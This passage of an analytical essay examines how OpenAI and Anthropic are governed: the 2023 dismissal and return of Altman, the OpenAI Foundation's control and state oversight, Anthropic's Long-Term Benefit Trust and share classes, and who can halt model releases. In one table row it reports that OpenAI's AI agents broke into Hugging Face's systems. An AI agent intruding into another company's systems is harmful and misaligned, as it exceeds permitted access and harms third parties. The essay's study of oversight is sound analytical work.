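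On Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They told him on a video call, minutes before the announcement. In a public statement they alleged that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and Fortune (2023) noted that the statement gave no details. Brockman, who as chair would normally have called the meeting, did not know about it in advance. The four also removed him from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

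Investors, including Microsoft, spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and Murati tried to rehire him and Brockman. On Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team there. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

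The board gave way on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation by outside lawyers. The lawyers concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the lawyers attributed the crisis to a breakdown in trust, but that what happened remains contested.

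Neither the employees nor Microsoft had legal power to remove the directors. Under the bylaws, only directors could appoint directors, so the old board had to agree to its own replacement. But the employees could quit and Microsoft could hire them, which could have left the board governing a company with almost no staff.

### Why the board lost

The episode can look like a legitimate body giving way to people with money at stake. The directors were trustees for OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity, and they were supposed to be able to act against the company's commercial interests. A Wired article republished by AIPressRoom said the board had arguably worked as intended, because it was independent of the business and used the power it had for that purpose. Many of the board's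 opponents had a financial interest. Employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which the dismissal put at risk, and Microsoft had invested billions.

Explaining the dismissal in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that, before the dismissal, Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents for the board, in which they accused Altman of a pattern of lying, particularly about safety. These accounts come from people who wanted him removed, and the lawyers' review did not find that his conduct required dismissal. But if Toner is right, management kept information about its most important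 deployment decision from the board that was supposed to oversee it.

On a less favourable view, the directors failed to explain themselves to people whose cooperation they needed. Employees learned from the announcement that the board no longer trusted Altman, but not what he had done. Microsoft received little notice. Two and a half years later, witnesses in a lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring blamed bad legal advice for the board's conduct, but experts told Atkins (2026) that poor governance was the more likely cause.

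The directors had no legal duty to justify themselves to the staff, who were not their principals. Their duty was to pursue the mission, and they were accountable to the public through Delaware's attorney general. But the staff were about to lose valuable shares, and perhaps their jobs, and the directors gave them no reasons they could examine and weigh against those losses. Such reasons might have divided the staff. The directors might still have lost, since even a detailed case against Altman would not have saved the share sale.

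The 745 signatures are weaker evidence of what staff believed than they appear, because Toner said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Under Simmons's conditions for consent, support does not count for much if refusing it would have serious consequences. Even freely given support would have come from OpenAI's employees, not from the public its mission was meant to protect.

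Dismissing a chief executive is also a drastic way to control releases. If a board hears about a launch in advance, it can delay it and leave management in place. Afterwards, it can only correct the decision or replace the people who made it. If Altman kept the directors uninformed, as Toner alleged, he left them with fewer options short of removing him.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit concentrated on charity in areas such as health and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

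The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to oppose the revised plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, sets out that state's conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice announced similar terms the next day in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

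The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N stock. As long as the Foundation holds that stock, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can elect directors.

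Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers critical of the restructuring, cites Article V of the new company's certificate of incorporation, which allows two-thirds of shareholders to remove a director but, without the Foundation's support, no more than one-third of the board in any 12 months. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year. The Foundation would choose all the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director who delays releases but could not install one who promises to speed them up.

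The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, about 26% of the company at the restructuring. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removing a director, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds of the total. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that this makes removing directors difficult, but argues that the right to do so still weakens the Foundation's control. Directors who know that investors could dismiss them may hesitate to hold back a profitable model.

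On safety and security matters, the certificate requires directors to consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. The ordinary balancing duty applies to everything else. Not For Private Gain pointed out in a letter to the attorneys general that this is narrower than the earlier arrangement, in which the mission came first in everything the business did. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release under a contract with the company. Section 122(18) probably gives that contract firm legal support because the Foundation is a shareholder.

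OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", and its interpretation could decide which duty applies. The term clearly covers releasing a model that can write computer viruses. It is less clear whether it covers lobbying against a safety law, and *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the agreements for not explicitly covering lobbying.

OpenAI needs the Foundation's consent to change the company's mission, and the Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days beforehand. The Conversation's article revealed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on a tax form covering 2024. But the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which rewording a tax form doesn't amend.

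### The attorneys general as enforcers

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there. Because the Foundation is a charity, both attorneys general can go to court if its directors neglect the mission, for instance by keeping company directors who undermine it. If a company has no nonprofit above it, only its shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance.

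The memorandum requires senior company executives to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year. Both parties must consent in writing to end the memorandum, and any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The 21 days' notice also applies before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a reduction of its own Class N rights. Bonta's office can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. The office has no veto under the memorandum, so it would have to persuade a court to stop the change.

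The two officials act as representatives of humanity, but only two US states elect them. Jennings answers to voters in Delaware, which has about a million people, and Bonta to voters in California, which benefits from OpenAI's jobs and taxes. In the memorandum, OpenAI committed to keeping both headquarters in California. Someone in Peru endangered by a release can't vote for either official or require them to sue. But the officials hold public office and have no shares to sell, so they were better placed than OpenAI's employees or Microsoft to judge whether the board was keeping to its mission.

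In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed how far OpenAI had met the conditions and raised doubts. These doubts do not establish a breach, because the group campaigns for stronger oversight and much of the evidence is not public.

| Condition | Not For Private Gain's assessment, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors | Met |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In doubt, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July |
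| Within a year, at least one director besides the safety committee's chair serves only on the Foundation's board | Not yet met, with the deadline in late October |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | In doubt, because many have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the industry |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | In doubt, because the Foundation seemed to have no staff dedicated to oversight |
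| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | First report not yet published |

The third condition addresses the overlap between the two boards, which weakens the whole arrangement. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the boards as virtually identical, with Foundation directors who largely defer to Altman. In September 2026 the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was still the only Foundation director known to have no seat on the company's board. The Foundation's power to remove company directors means little if those directors would have to use it against themselves. A director on both boards also owes different duties in each role, so she might weigh investors' interests as a company director and then have to ignore them as a trustee of the Foundation.

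The Foundation has its own financial interest. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public needs caution. The conflict is milder than a private investor's because the money would go to charity, but the Foundation is still not a neutral judge of releases whose success would make it richer.

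A new appointment could help with both problems. On 9 September OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join the Foundation's board and its safety committee, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He left in 2021 to study whether AI systems might threaten the people who make them. He said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment would also satisfy the third condition.

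OpenAI also changed the vote needed to dismiss its chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to approve a dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributed this account of the change to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. The new threshold would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted against him. But on a larger board with nine non-employee directors, four could keep him in office against the wishes of the other five.

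The Foundation can get around that threshold by replacing the directors who refuse to dismiss him. It would be using its power over the board to settle a dispute about one executive, and staff and investors might resist, as they resisted the directors in 2023.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $44 million, sued the company and its leaders in 2024. He claimed that they had abandoned its founding purpose for profit, and asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman lose his board seat. Musk owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI countersued him, alleging that he was trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

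The trial began in late April 2026. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had filed his claims too late. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, whether the restructuring served the public, or whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman in 2023. A year before the trial, the judge had excluded Musk's claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that a trustee owes.

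The verdict also did not decide what the attorneys general may do, since they were not parties to the case. Bonta's office had declined to join the case in April 2025, six months before signing the memorandum. The trial did give outsiders new information, including Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this description leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company.

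Musk and the firefighters' pension fund both lost because they waited too long to sue, and neither court ruled on whether the arrangement was proper. The lawsuits had little else in common, but both show a weakness in relying on courts to supervise a board. A structure can become hard to challenge within a few years of its creation, possibly before anyone has seen how well it works when a model is dangerous.

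### What a share offering could change

OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the company's certificate between the restructuring and September 2026. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive an offering.

The company could sell ordinary shares that carry no vote in the election of directors, and the Foundation would still appoint the whole board. But if the sale reduced the Foundation's ordinary stake from 26% to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their votes, rather than 90%, to remove a director over its opposition. A shareholder with $2 million in stock could also sue the directors for failing to balance the company's interests, although the directors must still disregard investors' profits on safety and security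 matters.

Investors might ask for more than that, and the Foundation could agree. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N stock. In September 2026, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control, in which case California's attorney general would have 21 days to examine the plan and decide whether to go to court.

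## Giving a trust the power to choose directors: Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company beneath it. Anthropic's seven co-founders, all former OpenAI employees, gave a smaller version of that power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and can remove them. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can't approve or stop a model themselves.

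In 2023 Anthropic explained why it wanted a trust to choose directors. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain over the harms it causes them. Members of the public have no contract with it and can't charge it for putting them at risk. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors towards profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic allows its directors to weigh the public's interests, but this gives the public no power over them. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", which can vote for directors but has no stake in the share price.

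### How the trust works

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the design. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustee misuses the money. The trust's purpose, like the company's, is to combine the pursuit of profit with developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, while respecting the interests of people the company affects. Trustees who tried to close Anthropic down to remove all risk would struggle to reconcile that with the trust's purpose.

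Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees, someone else must be able to enforce it. The Trust Agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not give the percentage or the period. The people who can sue the trustees are therefore those whose profits the trustees might reduce. The farmer in Peru from the earlier example cannot sue them. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also has no charity above it for an attorney general to supervise.

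The trust's power comes from a special class of shares called Class T. At first these shares let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an untested structure, and it argued that a young company often works best with few parties to consult.

The trust has five trustees. Their authority began with Anthropic's board, which chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues reconsider each of them every year. They must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments but do not need their agreement.

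The trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding work plainly out of proportion to its benefit. Neither reason would normally cover the results of a safety test. But Morley and colleagues give these reasons only as examples, and they don't say who decides a dispute over a refusal.

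### What a worried trustee can do

Suppose a trustee learns that Anthropic will release a model in two weeks, and that some of its testers think the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. She can't order a delay. Management and the board decide on releases under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the board to make the consequential decisions. She can ask for the test results and raise her concerns with the directors. If they won't act, the trustees can remove the directors they elected and choose others. The new majority could then delay the release or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive themselves.

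These steps could easily take longer than two weeks. The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said that releasing a model is one of them. A new board could still withdraw the model after release, but it could not undo any harm the model had already caused.

The trust may have more influence before a crisis than during one. Directors who know the trustees can replace them have a reason to take safety seriously from the start, and Anthropic gave this as a main purpose of the design. This influence is hard to observe from outside, because a cautious decision looks the same whether the directors feared the trustees or agreed with them.

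During the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His answer is less convincing now that the trust can elect a majority of the board. Those directors could dismiss the chief executive, and employees and investors could respond as they did at OpenAI.

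### Changing the trust before the share offering

Anthropic wanted to be able to correct the trust without making it easy to abolish as soon as it became inconvenient. Morley and colleagues describe three routes for changing the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the shareholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it. This route closed once the trustees could elect a majority of the board, since they would then have been making agreements with directors they had chosen.
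3. A supermajority of shareholders approves it without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe" and said that the required supermajority would grow over time, but did not give the figures. In 2024 a newsletter obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and published the relevant wording. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* confirms that the threshold rose from 75% to 85%, but shows that shareholders could also meet the requirement by voting class by class.

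| Votes needed to change the trust's rights in the certificate | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Either: all shares with general voting rights, counted together | 75% | 85% |
| Or all three of these: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than half | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | More than half | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than half | 75% |

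The 75% and 85% thresholds exclude non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own Class T shares. An investor with only non-voting shares therefore had no say in the decision, however much it had invested. After the increase, holders of 16% of the votes could defeat a proposal under the combined count. Under the class-by-class count, outside investors needed the support of the holders of most of the founders' stock.

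The higher thresholds took effect a year after the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A clause quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* set the date for gaining that power as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. AI Lab Watch placed that date in November 2024.

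The certificate also required at least 75% of the board to approve the change, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trustees had elected three of the five, any change needed the votes of at least two directors they had chosen, and the trustees could replace a director who was about to support it.

This is hard to reconcile with the statement that shareholders could act without the trustees. AI Lab Watch suggested that the statement might refer to the Trust Agreement, a separate document that was not public. But Morley and colleagues write that the same procedures covered both documents. Shareholders may not have needed the trustees' formal consent, but they could not change the certificate without the votes of directors whom the trustees had elected.

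As another protection, the certificate required Anthropic to give the trust five days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total votes. A buyer could still have gathered a large minority of the votes without this clause requiring notice to the trustees. AI Lab Watch would have preferred notice of any transfer above 2%, but admitted that it did not know how much trouble this would cause the company.

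### The share classes after the offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders raised $107.3 billion at $83 a share, including $26 billion from a private sale to investors such as Google and Microsoft, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of common stock.

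| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also hold some | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
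| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Class N shares usually become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a business partner that can't vote its shares can sell them to a buyer who can.

Founder LLC holds a single Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that its number of votes adjusts to keep the founders at 50.1% of the vote. If the other shares have 499 million votes, the Class F share has 501 million. If Anthropic issues enough new Class A shares to double the other shares' votes, the Class F share's votes double too. The founders can therefore sell much of their ordinary stock, or let the company issue more, without losing their majority.

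Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, whatever the size of their stake, and a majority normally decides. Any four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic's board had seven seats in September 2026, so the trust's majority is four directors. Four founders could elect the other three directors even if the remaining founders and every public investor voted against them, but they could not elect or remove any of the four chosen by the trust.

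Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control the 50.1% alone. He has one of the seven votes inside Founder LLC, and he and the other founders each have about 1.6% of the company's total votes through their own Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority. If the founders can't reach even a simple majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided enough members take part. For example, if one founder had left, the other six split evenly, and Class A shareholders voted 60% in favour, the Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40, so the public investors would decide the outcome.

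The founders' majority can also end if Founder LLC is dissolved or too few founders remain. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. While the majority lasts, if only three founders remained, two of them could apparently direct 50.1% of the votes on an ordinary matter.

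Once Class F ends, Class A shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. If Class T still existed, the trust would keep its right to choose most of the board. Its position would then be stronger than it is now, because no group of founders would have a guaranteed majority of the other votes.

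Because the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating and governance committee to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The offering probably changed the 2024 thresholds. The class-by-class count relied on preferred stock, which normally becomes common stock when a company lists, and the Class F share did not yet exist. The registration statement's opening summary says that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors. Libnanews reports that Class T has its own conditions for amendment but does not state them. KSL adds that Anthropic has planned for the possible end of Class T, and that directors would still have to follow the provisions on public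 benefit. None of these accounts establishes what vote would now end the trust's power.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company through their Class F share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

An ordinary shareholder vote can't do this. The Class F share counts on general matters but not in the election of the trust's directors. The founders also wouldn't need the employees' help in an ordinary vote, since 50.1% is already a majority. Mowshowitz's claim must therefore depend on a special vote in which the employees' Class E shares count. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) offers some support for this. It reported that employees would receive shares to break ties on some corporate issues, but did not say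 whether ending the trust's rights was one of them.

Mowshowitz can be right only if the new rules set a threshold below the old 85% or give the employees' class a special role. If the 85% rule still applied and the Class F share counted, the founders would start with 50.1% of the votes. Their own Class A shares would add about 11.2 points, bringing them to 61.3%. They would need another 23.7 points from the remaining 38.7, or about 61% of everyone else's votes. Employees who own Class A shares could supply some of those votes, but they would have to hold a very large block to supply all of them.

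The board is another obstacle. Delaware law normally requires directors to approve a change to a company's certificate before shareholders vote on it, and the trust chose most of Anthropic's directors. A clause already in the certificate could avoid this by ending Class T automatically after a particular vote. The claim is therefore plausible, but the 50.1% figure does not prove it.

The founders and employees might not need a vote. If directors chosen by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders and much of the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

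### How the trustees have used their power

According to AI Lab Watch, the trustees were due to elect a director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the first director they chose, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. AI Lab Watch asked why this was delayed and how the trustees had selected him, and found no answer in the certificate.

The trust also lost two of its first five members within a year. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. A later comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticised the trustees for replacing neither and for leaving a seat on the company's board empty. The trust, designed for five members, then had three. Christiano's departure was a particular loss because he had founded the Alignment Research Center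 and worked directly on the technical problem of making AI systems safe.

The trustees later elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. In January 2026 the trust appointed as a trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has served as a justice of the Supreme Court of California and as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader and one of the original five trustees, still chaired the trust that October.

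Kreps stepped down from the board in May 2026, and one of its seven seats was still vacant in September. If the trust was entitled to four seats and his was one of them, it had chosen at most three of the six serving directors, too few to outvote the others. The trustees could have fixed this themselves by filling the seat.

The trustees' financial independence also doesn't extend to the directors they elect. The trustees have no shares in Anthropic, but a director may lose money by voting to delay a release. Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. Financial Express also reported that a charitable fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. A donor can't take money back out of such a fund, but Hastings may still want its holdings to grow.

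### Too weak, or in need of a brake

Before the certificate was published, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that nobody could judge a shareholder "failsafe" without knowing how many votes it needed. It also argued that the company and shareholders might be able to use their right to enforce the trust to undermine it. Some of this criticism is now weaker. The certificate answered part of the question about votes, at least until the offering. The comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also reported advice, which its writer had not verified, that the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

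Mowshowitz criticizes the people more than the votes. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The appointments give him some support, since Hastings, Narasimhan and Cuéllar are known for their work in entertainment, medicine and law. But a director doesn't need to be able to test a model to insist that someone competent does so. Narasimhan has relevant experience, since he runs a company that must satisfy regulators before it can sell a drug. The board's weakness would show if the testers disagreed and no director could judge who was right.

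Others think that a trust without a fail-safe would be too strong. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that people who can override investors for the sake of a mission may harm both the investors and the mission. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

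*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes the consequences. Several American states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, though other causes may have contributed over that time. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. It later spun off its ice-cream business.

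Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of their aim in 2023, though he did not say that they had done the wrong thing. They dismissed Altman partly to make the company safer, but he returned and most of them left. Fried prefers Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. He expects trustees who know this to push the company in a safer direction but stop before investors revolt. He also points out that the trust chooses only a majority of the board, and that some board decisions need a supermajority, which further limits the trust's influence.

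The evidence for this view comes from only three companies, and Fried acknowledges that Anthropic's arrangement is untested under pressure. Ben & Jerry's is also an awkward example for the argument about protecting the mission. Its directors failed because Unilever bypassed them, and a formal right to dismiss them might only have let Unilever do so sooner. The case better supports the claim that investors need protection, since Unilever bore much of the cost of a decision it had opposed.

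Shareholders could use a fail-safe to correct trustees who are too cautious or too willing to take risks, but they are more likely to use it against caution. If the trustees chose directors who delayed a valuable model without good reason, shareholders would lose money and have a strong incentive to vote. They would have less incentive to vote against directors who took too much risk with strangers' lives, because the company might be very profitable until something went wrong. Anthropic said that the trust was mainly for extreme events, in which the interests of shareholders and the public are most likely to diverge. Investors would also be most tempted to dismiss the trustees during such events.

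The share offering may have changed who controls the fail-safe. In June 2026 Fried described it as a power held by investors, but public shareholders now have less than half of the general votes. If the Class F share counts in a vote to end the trust, public shareholders can't reach a supermajority without the founders. The founders may care more about the mission than outside investors do, but they include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

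## Safety policies and committees that can stop a release

Boards and trusts choose an AI company's leaders, but the decision to release a particular model usually follows a safety framework. The company writes this framework itself, so the framework's value depends partly on who can change it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A High model makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for example by planning and carrying out a novel attack on well-defended computers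 when given only a goal. OpenAI may release a High model only after its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Before a release, evaluators report on what the model can do, and a second report describes the safeguards. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend release, or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

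| Question | Who | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | "expert recommendations" |
| Who decides? | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | "all final decisions" |
| Who can overrule? | The board | "may reverse a decision" |
| Who can rewrite the policy? | The chief executive, after the group's recommendation | "the standard decision-making process" |

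The advisory group is an agent of the chief executive, who appoints its members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms that only the chief executive can renew. The group can't hold up a release by refusing to make a recommendation, because the chief executive may decide without one. Even if every member thought a model too dangerous to release, the chief executive could release it unless the board stepped in.

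Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and they may report a suspected breach of the policy. But a chief executive who hears a warning and releases the model anyway hasn't necessarily breached the policy, which allows him to accept the remaining risk. Estlund's objection to treating experts as bosses would justify keeping the group as advisers, but it doesn't give the chief executive a better claim than theirs to decide for strangers.

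The chief executive also approves changes to the framework, so he can relax a rule that constrains him, though the board can reverse his decision. Saunders and his colleagues had persuaded OpenAI to commit to not releasing any model in the Critical category, but the 2025 version of the framework lets OpenAI release one if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This change may be smaller than it looks, because good safeguards could already lower a model's rating. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests with the safeguards in place, whereas it now rates the model's capabilities and judges the safeguards separately.

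OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a California law and a European Union code of practice. It covers much smaller disasters than the first, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to it. The company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a phrase that doesn't require either body to approve them. OpenAI has 30 days after an update to publish the changes and its reasons, so the public may learn of a new rule only after it takes effect.

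A company can also change how a policy works by reorganising the people who carry it out. In 2025 OpenAI's head of preparedness moved to other work, and a spokesperson said the company had placed "all governance" of safety under the advisory group, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. The same people may still do the same tests, but a separate team with its own head is better placed to object to a release than specialists spread across teams with other priorities.

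### The Safety and Security Committee

The strongest check on OpenAI's chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 and which sits outside the company's management. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described it as having "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Since the restructuring, the committee has belonged to the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter chairs it, and OpenAI named Paul Christiano to it in September 2026.

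Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the committee can require the company to add safeguards or to halt a release. Its authority is harder to revoke than the advisory group's, because a chief executive can replace the advisers and approve a new framework but can't cancel California's memorandum alone. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the agreements and called the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety and security the most important. That duty also helps the committee, because directors who follow it can't resist a halt on the ground that it would cost investors money.

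The two formal requests for delay that Kolter described in court are the main public evidence of how the committee has used its position. A request is weaker than an order, and if management agrees to it, nobody learns whether the committee could have enforced the delay.

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) objects that the committee's decisions are not public and that it did not prevent OpenAI from giving ChatGPT mental health features, despite warnings from former employees and others. The article recommends Meta's Oversight Board as a model for AI companies, and its author is a founding member of that board. The mental health example is weak evidence, because the committee may never have considered the features, and the Preparedness Framework is about much larger disasters. The complaint about secrecy is more serious, because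 an outsider who sees a model released can't tell whether the committee studied it closely, approved it after a brief look or never discussed it.

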